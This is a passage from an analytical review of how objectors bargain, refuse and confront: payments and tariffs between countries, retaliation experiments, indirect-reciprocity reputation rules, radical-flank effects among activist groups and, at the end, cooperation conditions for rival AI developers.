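Heyen and colleagues leave payments between countries out of their model because voters often oppose them, but payments could prevent many clashes. In the case of small disagreement, compared with a clash, the joint programme saves A 2.9 and costs B only 0.25 more. A could therefore pay B to accept it and still be much better off. Voters may also be more flexible when their government faces an expensive contest. The usual danger is that payments encourage other countries to threaten a clash.

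B could penalise A instead of warming the planet. Warming cancels part of the cooling A wanted, which gives A a reason to release more aerosols. A tariff that ends when A accepts an agreement does not have this effect. In the case of large disagreement, a penalty of just over 1 would make A prefer the joint programme to cooling alone, and the programme would reduce B's loss by 6.7. That is more than half of what B would gain from a moratorium, which A would accept only if the penalty exceeded 13.5.

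Opposition is most likely to produce a bargain when both sides would lose a lot in a contest and the objector demands something its opponent can accept. It is likely to produce a contest when the objector would lose little by fighting, or when each side's countermeasure gives the other a reason to do more. Each side also needs a reasonably accurate idea of what the other wants. Heyen and colleagues assume that both sides have this, but a real government might easily mistake a firm refusal for a bluff.

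### Retaliation

Outsiders may respond to a penalty by imposing one of their own. If each outsider in the ten-actor example can make each member lose 0.1, three members facing seven outsiders can lose 0.7 each, far more than the 0.2 each gains from the coalition. Nine members facing one outsider can lose only 0.1 each, out of a gain of 2.6. Retaliation is therefore most dangerous to a new club, so its founders have good reason to recruit large partners or make modest demands before they impose penalties.

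People also retaliate when it does not benefit them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had groups of four play a public goods game in sixteen cities around the world. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens, the same return as in the ten-actor example. In one version, players could spend tokens after each round to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target.

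Players everywhere punished people who contributed less than they did, but in some cities they also often punished people who contributed more. Where this was common, the option to punish increased cooperation much less. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of high contributors in societies with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of offences such as tax evasion. Some of this punishment was probably revenge by free riders, who assumed that the high contributors had punished them earlier.

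Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

The people in these experiments played for small sums, whereas governments have more to lose and more time to think. Governments can also agree in advance that a penalty will come from the whole club and end when the target complies. This may make the penalty look less like a personal attack and leave the target with no single member to blame. But a government that cares about its standing at home may still retaliate at a loss, and models that assume every country maximises its income will underestimate how often this happens.

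Nordhaus would change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. This would presumably need the consent of many countries that might have to pay the tariffs. In his model they have a reason to agree if the tariff is low, because even countries that stay out then gain more from the members' emission cuts than they lose in trade. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate, and says countries should take this risk only if the climate benefits are clearly worth it.

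## Refusing one partner without losing the others

An actor that opposes one party can face retaliation from that party and can also lose partners who have no quarrel with the actor. For example, if a country refuses to share battery technology with a neighbour that broke its emissions pledge, a third country that sees the refusal but does not know about the pledge may conclude that the first country is an unreliable partner.

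The theory of indirect reciprocity deals with this problem. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, whereas indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, so helping someone can benefit the helper even if the two never meet again. Theorists usually study it with the donation game. Each round randomly pairs a donor and a recipient from a large group, and the donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient cannot repay the donor directly, so a selfish donor gains from helping only if later donors know about it and respond.

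Reputations of this kind can sustain contributions to a shared cause. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a helping game, using the same pseudonyms in both. Players who had not contributed to the public good received help less often in the next round, and contributions stayed high. When players learned that no more helping rounds would follow, contributions collapsed. Withholding help can therefore put pressure on free riders more cheaply than fines or tariffs. But it works only if people who withhold help from a free rider are not mistaken for free riders themselves.

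### Two ways to judge a refusal

Under image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998, an actor's score rises by one point each time it helps and falls by one each time it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Others help those with a positive score. Under standing, which Sugden proposed in 1986, an actor loses good standing by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing to help a wrongdoer.

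In an invented example, c is 1, b is 3, and observers look only at an actor's latest act. A shirker has just refused to help a country in good standing. In the first round, the shirker asks an objector for help. In the second, the objector needs help from a bystander, who follows whichever rule is in force. The objector's total payoff over both rounds is as follows.

| Rule | Objector refuses the shirker | Objector helps the shirker |
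|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 2 |
| Standing | 3 | 2 |

Under image scoring, the objector saves 1 by refusing the shirker but misses the 3 it would have received from the bystander. It therefore does better by helping, which leaves the shirker under no pressure to change. If the objector refuses anyway, the bystander refuses the objector in turn and also gets a bad score. Under the standing rule, the bystander excuses the objector's refusal, so refusing is the objector's best choice.

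An actor with a bad image can repair it by helping a reputable recipient at the next opportunity, but Sigmund (2012) notes that the actor is less likely to receive help until then. According to *A tale of two defectors*, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors, but standing can.

The objector faces a less severe dilemma if it can choose whom to help. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models players who can give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Image scoring then produces almost full cooperation, whereas it produces cycles of cooperation and defection when players are paired at random. An actor with limited technology to share can give it to someone other than the shirker, so observers see a gift as well as a refusal.

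### What the leading eight have in common

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for strategies that keep cooperation going when everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. Each strategy combines a way of rating donors as good or bad with a rule for when to help. The rating can depend on what the donor did and on the previous reputations of both donor and recipient. Of the 4,096 possible strategies, eight (now known as the "leading eight") produce full cooperation that no other strategy can invade.

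All eight strategies assign the donor the same reputation in five of the eight possible situations. Anyone who helps a good recipient becomes good, whatever they did before. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Unlike image scoring, none of the eight bases reputation only on whether the donor helped.

They differ about the other three situations. Some, for example, rate a good donor as bad for helping a wrongdoer. An actor that keeps working with a polluter for another goal may therefore lose the trust of some observers, though it may lose the trust of others if it refuses.

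### When observers disagree about the wrongdoer

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the eight strategies without assuming that players agree on who is good. In their main simulations, each of 50 players keeps a private list of who is good or bad. Bystanders have a 90 per cent chance of learning what a donor did, and anyone who learns it has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Help adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the donor's. Each simulation pits one of the eight strategies against two simpler ones, always helping and never helping. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

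The table gives each strategy's rating of the donor in the three disputed situations, and how common the strategy was in the long run.

| Strategy | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
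| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, but nobody helps |

Under all four strategies that almost disappeared, a donor with a bad reputation gains a good one by refusing to help another player with a bad reputation. When most players never help anyone, they mostly refuse one another and so earn good reputations. In a mixed group, players using the four strategies rated between 31 and 50 per cent of those who never helped as good. Simple standing, the rule that protected the objector in the three-actor example, is one of the four. Excusing actors who refuse a wrongdoer seems to work better when the excuse is limited to those in good standing. Otherwise a heavy polluter could improve its reputation by denouncing another.

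Consistent standing did best, but the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent even when it was common. A group that uses consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that further errors accumulate before the group has recovered.

Disagreements spread because observers judge a refusal by their own opinion of the recipient. Suppose an objector refuses to help a country it believes has broken its pledge, while most observers believe the country has kept it. The observers think the objector has refused to help a good country, so they rate the objector as bad. The refusal looks the same to them whether the objector or the observers are wrong about the pledge.

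Stern judging is especially vulnerable to disagreement between observers, because two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. If everyone sees every act and misreads 5 per cent of them, any two observers differ about what a donor did 9.5 per cent of the time. They disagree about the donor if they differ about the act or the recipient, but not both. If they start in full agreement, they disagree about 9.5 per cent of the group after everyone has received one new rating, 33 per cent after five and 44 per cent after ten. The figure approaches 50 per cent, as if they were rating at random. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players who used stern judging did end up with random opinions of one another.

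These disagreements don't arise if everyone relies on the same report. Earlier models assumed that a single observer tells everyone what happened, so a mistake misleads everyone equally. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that strategies that fail when opinions are private may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss information. They cite an experiment in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even though they had all witnessed the same events. But gossip can be false, and *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. Players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable.

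Reputations with more than two grades can also limit the damage from missed or misread acts. Milinski points out that someone with an image score of +15 will still have a positive score if observers miss a few of their acts. Similarly, an observer who misreads 5 per cent of acts will be wrong about an actor 5 per cent of the time if they judge it by its latest act, but only about 0.1 per cent of the time if it has behaved the same way five times and they go by the majority. Theorists are still working on these problems, as in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025).

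### Whether people excuse justified refusals

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, studied 23 groups of seven in which one player had secret instructions to refuse every request for help. Under standing, the other six should be able to refuse this player without harming their reputations. But those who did were themselves refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also gave more generously to others, as if they expected to have to make up for the refusals.

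One explanation is that tracking standing takes too much memory. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs to know whether the recipient had earlier refused someone, whether that refusal was justified, and so on. A single missing fact can make this judgment impossible, whereas an image score remains usable when a few past actions are unknown.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, showed players only one link of this chain. Their 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. In each round, one player in each pair could give the other $1.25 at a cost of $0.25 or $0.75, depending on the version of the game. In some sessions, the donor learned whether the recipient had last given or refused, and what the recipient's partner in that round had done the time before. The table shows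 how often donors gave.

| What the recipient last did | Giving cost $0.25 | Giving cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |

Donors were somewhat kinder to people whose refusal was justified, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also seemed to reward people less for helping someone who had refused, although this evidence is weak too. When giving was expensive, people who had refused with justification were still much less likely to get help than people who had given, no matter whom they gave to.

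*Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that people excuse justified refusals. In its experiment, 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor could spend 200 points to give the recipient 250, and always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In twelve of the sixteen groups, the donor could also find out what the recipient had known when making one of those decisions. This information was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

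Refusals were the subject of 62.5 per cent of requests when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when it was not. The study estimated that the odds of a refusing player later receiving help were about sixteen times higher if the person refused had helped nobody in three recent decisions than if that person had helped all three times. All but one of the players who consistently used this kind of information used it to excuse justified refusals.

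But donors asked for the information in only about a third of the cases where they could, and the most common strategy was to judge recipients by how often they had helped. Players who used this strategy helped 81 per cent of recipients who had given three times and 4 per cent of those who had refused three times. Making reasons available did not significantly raise cooperation, which was 48 per cent without them, 51 per cent when they cost points and 60 per cent when they were free.

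These results are easier to reconcile if people use different rules. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, find that several moral judgments coexist in every stable cooperative outcome of their model, and more than 75 per cent of the participants in their experiment played strategies the model predicts. The scoring rule a group uses also affects how much help people give and who receives it. In experiments by Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, image scoring produced more help overall than one version of standing, but that version was better at directing help to those who gave it. In a further experiment, Sugden's stricter version sustained reciprocal help most effectively.

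An objector should therefore expect a divided audience. Some observers will ask why it refused, and others will only count refusals.

### Explaining a refusal

None of these experiments let players make public statements, so any advice about what an objector should announce is an inference. The main evidence for publishing reasons is Swakman and colleagues' finding that people who learn the context of a refusal often excuse it. Most donors didn't ask for that context, so an objector would do well to give its reasons when it refuses. The donors also saw an accurate record of what the refuser had known. An accusation without evidence would probably persuade fewer people, so the country with the battery technology should publish the broken pledge alongside the emissions data.

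A shared record can help even more. Bolton and colleagues cite the Maghribi, eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who wrote one another letters about the agents they employed overseas. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. If that agent later traded as a merchant, other agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations, because the traders knew from the letters what he had done. States could similarly have a body that both sides trust report on who has kept their pledges, although a biased body would mislead everyone at once.

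Some observers count refusals and ignore the reasons for them. An actor can offset a refusal in their eyes by visibly helping others, as the players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment did. Under image scoring, an actor that refuses one partner and helps three still has a score of +2. An actor that opposes nearly everyone gives too little help to offset its refusals, and observers may not read its explanations either. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, donors asked for context most often when a recipient had a mixed record, and less often when it had refused every time.

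The theory supports applying one standard to friends and rivals, because standing excuses a refusal on the basis of what the target did, not who it is. Suppose three allies and three rivals of the objector have all broken their pledges, and it helps the allies but refuses the rivals. An observer who compares the six cases will have little reason to believe that the broken pledges explain the refusals, even if the objector sincerely says so. Observers who follow consistent standing would also hold the help given to the allies against the objector. A single standard can still allow for differences in ability. Marietta Leina argues that standing rules need to account for people who find it harder to help, and a published exemption for poor countries would do this without favouring friends.

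The objector should also state what would end its opposition. Under all eight leading strategies, a wrongdoer regains good standing once it helps a recipient in good standing, and an objector that still refuses to help it then loses its own. Announcing a condition in advance lets observers see when the refusal should stop. Everyone should be able to check the condition in the same way, as with a 10 per cent cut in emissions by a given year according to an agreed inventory. If the objector asks only for "good faith", each observer has to judge privately whether the wrongdoer has shown it, and observers may again disagree about who the wrongdoer is.

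## When one group cooperates and another confronts

An actor that wants some opponents confronted and others helped can leave one of these jobs to another group. In campaigns against companies, one group may organise protests and boycotts while another offers expertise and a public endorsement. Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 to reduce its environmental footprint. The company gained expertise, a better reputation and some protection from more hostile environmental groups. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) uses game theory to study how such groups affect each other's results.

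### Bidding for protection

In the model, two firms face two activist groups that want the same thing, such as stronger privacy for internet users. Each firm first offers the cooperative group a privacy policy, measured by the profit the firm would give up. The group can work with only one firm, so it chooses between the offers, and its endorsement is worth r to the firm it chooses. The confrontational group then attacks the other firm with a campaign that threatens harm h, and that firm ends the campaign by making concessions that cost it h.

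A firm that wins with an offer of x ends up with r − x, and a firm that loses ends up with −h. Winning is therefore better as long as x is less than r + h. If the cooperative group simply takes the higher offer, the firms outbid each other until both offer

x = r + h

If the endorsement is worth 10 to a firm (r) and the attack does 20 in harm (h), each firm offers 30. The winner gains 10 from the endorsement and gives up 30, so it loses 20, as much as the firm under attack. If h rises to 30, the offer rises to 40 and both firms lose 30. The cooperative group makes no threats, but it gets a better policy from its partner because another group threatens the firms.

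This depends on the partnership preventing an attack. Baron and colleagues note that protection may cover only one issue, since union-backed campaigners continued to target Wal-Mart for opposing unions. The most radical groups may also ignore the partnership. If the chosen firm still had a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, it would offer only r + h/2, or 20 in the first example.

The model also assumes that firms act separately, but they can respond to a threat together. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup and three other banks then established the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries followed the principles.

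### Why the more responsible firm can offer less

The firms may not know whether the cooperative group prefers one of them. Suppose one firm already has a basic privacy policy and the other has none. Let b be how much less the responsible firm can offer and still be as attractive to the group as the other firm. A negative b means the group prefers the other firm. Both firms know only that b is equally likely to be anywhere within some range.

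If r is 10, h is 20 and b lies between −6 and 6, both firms offer 24 instead of 30. When the group simply takes the higher offer, a firm that bids slightly less than its rival is certain to lose, but here it is only a little more likely to lose. At 24, each firm wins half the time, so bidding one unit less saves it about 0.5 on average. The lower bid also reduces its chance of winning by one twelfth, which costs it 0.5 because winning leaves it 6 better off than losing. The firm therefore has no reason to change its bid.

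If b instead lies between −3 and 9, the cooperative group probably favours the responsible firm. It chooses that firm 58 per cent of the time, even though the firm offers 23 and its rival offers 25. Firms therefore have a reason to behave well even before anyone threatens them. The confrontational group may increase the responsible firm's advantage by planning a milder campaign against it, although that firm then has less to fear from losing and offers even less.

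### Paying for the other group's campaign

A stronger threat raises the offers, so the cooperative group may gain by helping to pay for the threat. The table uses the dollar amounts from an experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which r is 20 and the confrontational group has 10 of its own to spend.

| Cooperative group contributes | Harm threatened | Offer to cooperative group | Offer minus contribution | Both groups' gains minus contribution |
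|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 | 52 | 72 | 52 | 104 |

A cooperative group that counts only what it achieves itself should contribute 10, because contributing another 10 would raise its partner's offer by only 7. But the second 10 would also raise the concessions from the firm under attack by 7, making the combined gain 14, so a group that cares about both gains should contribute 20.

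Groups can also help each other without giving money, by lending staff or writing joint letters, and an outside donor can support both kinds of group. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to several other groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund. The cooperative group benefits from the confrontational group's campaign even without any such help, and even if the two have never spoken.

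### The online experiment

Baron and colleagues used an online experiment to estimate how much people favour the responsible firm and whether they would fund the other group's campaign. It produced 837 usable responses from people who each played one role: the cooperative group, the confrontational group, the responsible firm or the firm that only maximised profit. In another version of the confrontational role, participants could plan a different campaign against each firm. The researchers later combined the choices of randomly drawn participants in 120,000 simulated rounds for each version of the game, rather than having participants play against one another live.

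The firms offered more when the threatened harm was greater, but their average offers were $8 to $14 below r + h. In the simulated rounds where both firms faced the same threat, the responsible firm offered about $48 to $50 and its rival about $51 to $52. The cooperative group chose the responsible firm 67 to 70 per cent of the time.

Confrontational participants who could treat the firms differently planned to spend about $12 against the responsible firm and $21 against its rival. The responsible firm then offered only $39 to $45, compared with $52 to $53 from its rival, and still won between 51 and 63 per cent of the time.

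Of the 161 people who played the cooperative group, 32 per cent gave nothing to the confrontational group, 50 per cent gave $10 and 17 per cent gave $20. The average was $8.60. Those who said they wanted to maximise what both groups achieved gave $11.20 on average, and those who cared only about their own results gave $4.70.

Baron and colleagues say that the experiment calibrates their model and does not test it. It measures how much the groups favour one firm, whether they realise that one group's threat helps the other, and whose achievements they count, all of which affect the model's predictions. The experiment could not show whether confrontation works, because the instructions stated that a firm under attack would do best to concede.

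The contribution figures also call for caution. Participants in the cooperative role read in their instructions that their group's appeal to firms depended on how much harm the other group could cause, and that their group was willing to contribute. Many may therefore have funded the campaign because the instructions suggested it. Leaders of real organisations would also have to consider donors, staff and the law.

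### What a radical group does to support for a moderate one

The bidding model leaves out the public. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a confrontational group's effect, good or bad, on moderate groups with the same cause. A radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable by contrast. It can also make the whole movement, including the moderates, look extreme.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics were either moderate or radical. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. All participants then read the same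 description of a second, moderate group.

Participants supported the moderate group slightly more when the first group had used radical tactics. They also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Radical aims had little effect, so a group that peacefully demands an end to all meat-eating may do little to increase support for a group that wants better conditions on farms.

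*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two student projects in which participants read invented news articles about a pair of protest groups. The first study had 485 British participants and concerned a university that was cutting back on sustainable catering. Participants supported a peaceful group more when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard (an average of 4.12 on a seven-point scale) than when both groups were peaceful (3.36).

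In the second study, 455 Americans read about protests against fracking. The contrast between a peaceful group and a violent one mainly reduced support for the violent group, which was 1.91 when the other group was peaceful and 2.70 when the other group was also violent. The peaceful group's gain from the contrast was not statistically significant overall, although participants with strong environmental views did support that group more.

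*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a student replication of the first study with 127 Americans, found almost no effect on support for the peaceful group. The table compares the five experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

| Experiment | Participants compared | Rise in support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,117 | 0.14 |
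| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,655 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Kane's sample was large enough to cast doubt on an effect of 0.50 among Americans, but far too small to rule out one of 0.14. The table most likely means that moderates usually gain a little in experiments of this kind. However, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* casts doubt on even a small gain, because it found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group after people learned of extreme protests.

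*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 members of the public about Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. The survey gives better evidence about real protests than an experiment with an invented article can, but weaker evidence that awareness of Just Stop Oil caused the added support, because someone who starts following climate news may hear more about both organisations.

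Radicals usually lose support. In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. The effect on the wider cause is less clear. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme protests made people less willing to join the movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider movement.

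### Contrast and guilt by association

Moderates should gain most when people can easily tell the two groups apart. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group can make the difference clearer by openly distancing itself from the radicals, while opponents of the movement can try to link the two. They acknowledge that their experiments may have made the contrast easier to notice, because participants read about the groups one after the other. Outside an experiment, someone who hears about a violent protest and then a peaceful one three months later may remember only that animal rights activists are violent.

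The groups' history may also matter. Dasch and colleagues told participants in the fracking study, but not the catering study, that the two groups had once been one, and suggest that this may explain the different results. The studies also differed in country, cause and type of violence, so this explanation is only a guess. Researchers disagree about whether moderates do better by keeping their distance from radicals or by working closely with them.

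The effect of a radical flank also depends on the audience. People who oppose a movement's aims are unlikely to join or fund a peaceful group just because a violent one exists. In the fracking study, the peaceful group gained about half a point among participants with strong environmental views and nothing among those with weak ones. A moderate group that needs donations from sympathisers may therefore benefit from a radical flank even if its opponents are not won over.

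### Winning concessions without winning support

A group can lose public support and still win concessions. In the bidding model, firms respond to the harm a campaign would do to their profits, so a boycott that most people dislike can work if it drives away enough advertisers. A moderate group may also become more popular without winning anything from the company.

In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) studied official decisions instead of opinions, using 778 applications for licences to run hydroelectric plants in the United States between 1987 and 2019. They counted protests against an application as radical opposition and formal objections as moderate opposition. About 12 per cent of the applications faced both at some point.

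The effect of combining protests and objections depended on how much freedom state regulators had to interpret the law. Where they had a lot, the combination made approval take 90 per cent longer, after allowing for the separate effects of each. That is about four extra years at the average waiting time. Where regulators had little, the combination made approval 33 per cent faster, saving the applicant about a year and a half.

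Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who gets blamed for the decision. A regulator with wide discretion is responsible for what it decides, so protests threaten its reputation, and it can calm them by giving the moderates some of what they want. A regulator with little discretion can say that it is only applying the law and direct critics to the politicians who wrote it. Those politicians can then dismiss the whole movement as extremist. Formal objections delayed approval in these states, so protests seem to have undone some of what the moderates achieved.

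The finding about faster approvals is the less secure one. Only 187 applications came from times and places where regulators had little freedom. If 12 per cent of those faced both tactics, the result is based on about two dozen cases. Activists may also choose to protest against unusual projects, whose waiting times could differ for other reasons. Regulators eventually licensed 88 per cent of all the plants, so activists mostly won delays rather than refusals. Delay can still be valuable if it makes a company change its plans, but it is a smaller victory than "concession" may suggest.

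Before relying on a radical flank, a moderate group should ask who makes the decision and whether that person can shift the blame. It should also consider the risk of repression. Dasch and colleagues cite research that links radical flanks both to political progress and to more repression, which falls on moderates as well as radicals.

### Whether one organisation can do both

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an American animal rights group, switches between cooperating with companies and confronting them. It buys shares in restaurant chains, which lets it negotiate in private with the threat of a public shareholder resolution. According to Baron and colleagues, it worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years. In 2009 it ended the truce and launched a "McCruelty" campaign over how the company's suppliers slaughtered animals. PETA thought McDonald's had fallen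 behind competitors such as Burger King, which had agreed under PETA's guidance to prefer suppliers that gassed chickens before slaughtering them.

An organisation that both cooperates and confronts has some advantages over two separate ones. It counts the gains from both firms, so it has reason to spend the amount that is best for the two combined. It also controls its own attacks, so PETA can promise McDonald's that PETA will not attack it, while the Environmental Defense Fund cannot promise Wal-Mart that other groups will leave the company alone.

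But the company has to believe that promise. An organisation that has won one concession can threaten a new campaign to get another, and a company that expects this will offer less at the start. The company may also refuse to show its partner how its suppliers operate if the partner could use the information in a later campaign. A group known only for cooperation has less to gain from breaking its word, because it relies mainly on companies' trust.

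Greenpeace also both cooperates and confronts. Staples, an office supplies chain, stopped buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia. Staples resumed buying after the company pledged to conserve forests, and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network continued to criticise Staples and protest at its stores, which made Greenpeace a more attractive partner even though Greenpeace runs aggressive campaigns elsewhere.

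In a 2014 survey by the business publication GreenBiz, companies rated Greenpeace above the median for influence and near the median for credibility. They rated the Environmental Defense Fund, the Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund highly on both. This fits the idea that specialists in cooperation earn more trust, but companies may simply prefer groups that do not criticise them. Baron and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether combining cooperation and confrontation in one organisation has any advantage over keeping them in separate organisations.

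An organisation can probably combine cooperation and confrontation most easily when it cooperates with one company, confronts another and applies the same published standard to both. Observers can then see that the target's conduct explains the difference in treatment, as with a justified refusal to help a wrongdoer. Confronting a current partner is harder. The organisation would need to agree in advance which failures would end the partnership, how much warning it would give and what it would do with confidential information.

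The role a group plays also depends on who else is involved. PETA looked moderate next to the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group that attacked two McDonald's outlets in California in 2004 and caused considerable damage.

### Secret coordination

A cooperative group could secretly fund a campaign while presenting itself to companies as a neutral adviser. In the bidding model, the group would not lose companies' trust by doing this, because they bid only once and care only about the size of the threat. But real partnerships last for years, and a company that discovered the payments might conclude that its adviser was running a protection racket.

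A small risk of discovery can cancel the benefit of contributing. In the table of contributions, giving 10 raises the cooperative group's own result from 50 to 55. If discovery would make the partner withdraw its whole offer of 65, the contribution is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 8 per cent. A group that counts both groups' gains could accept a chance of up to 31 per cent. Both figures leave out the later partnerships that a scandal would prevent.

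If secret payments between the groups were discovered, the moderates could also lose public support. They benefit from the contrast with the radicals because people see the two groups as separate, and evidence of payments would give opponents good reason to treat them as one. None of the experiments described here tested what happens when people learn of such a link. Grandy and Hiatt found no sign that those who filed objections to hydroelectric plants had also coordinated protests, and they warn that coordination can backfire.

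Even an alleged link between groups can cause controversy. Baron and colleagues report that critics, including the Center for Consumer Freedom, suggested in congressional hearings that PETA supported a periodical affiliated with the Animal Liberation Front, a more radical group, and had paid the legal fees of an activist linked to it. PETA described itself as a legal activist organisation but said it tried not to condemn other groups' efforts for animals if nobody was harmed. A company negotiating with PETA could reasonably wonder how separate the two groups were.

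A cooperative group can avoid most of this risk by staying out of the confrontation, and it will still benefit from the threat. It can truthfully tell a company that other groups may attack and that it does not control them. If it wants to fund a confrontational group that acts lawfully, it can disclose the grant and let companies decide whether they still want its help. Some will refuse, but those that accept will not later discover that the cooperative group hid the grant from them.

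## Partial agreements between rival AI developers and states

A company or state may believe that its own advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and still build it, because it expects a rival to do worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

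According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing to develop AI on the grounds that they would handle it more safely than their competitors, though at most one of them can be right.

### Five conditions for restraint

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when two competing companies will both develop AI responsibly, for instance by delaying a release until they have tested it properly. The companies can still compete on everything else. A company should be careful if

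p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Five conditions favour cooperation between an actor and its rival. The actor thinks the rival is likely to be careful (high trust), and it would gain a lot if both were careful (shared upside). Being the only careful one would not leave it too badly off (low exposure), and it would gain little from being careless while the rival was careful (low advantage). It would also do badly if neither were careful (shared downside).

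In an invented example, a is 6, b is −4, c is 5 and d is 0. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will be. The table shows how changing one payoff at a time affects this threshold.

| Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Shared upside: a rises from 6 to 8 | 57% |
| Low exposure: b rises from −4 to −1 | 50% |
| Low advantage: c falls from 5 to 3 | 57% |
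| Shared downside: d falls from 0 to −3 | 50% |

If c were 8, no amount of trust would be enough, because the company would do better by cutting corners even if it were certain its rival would not. Meetings that build trust therefore help only if a company cannot gain by cutting corners while its rival is careful.

A regulator can make cutting corners less profitable. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation, one for nuclear power and one for chemicals. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. They also say that being first may matter less in AI than people assume, since late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. If so, companies have less reason to cut corners.

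### When the leader and the laggard would each pause

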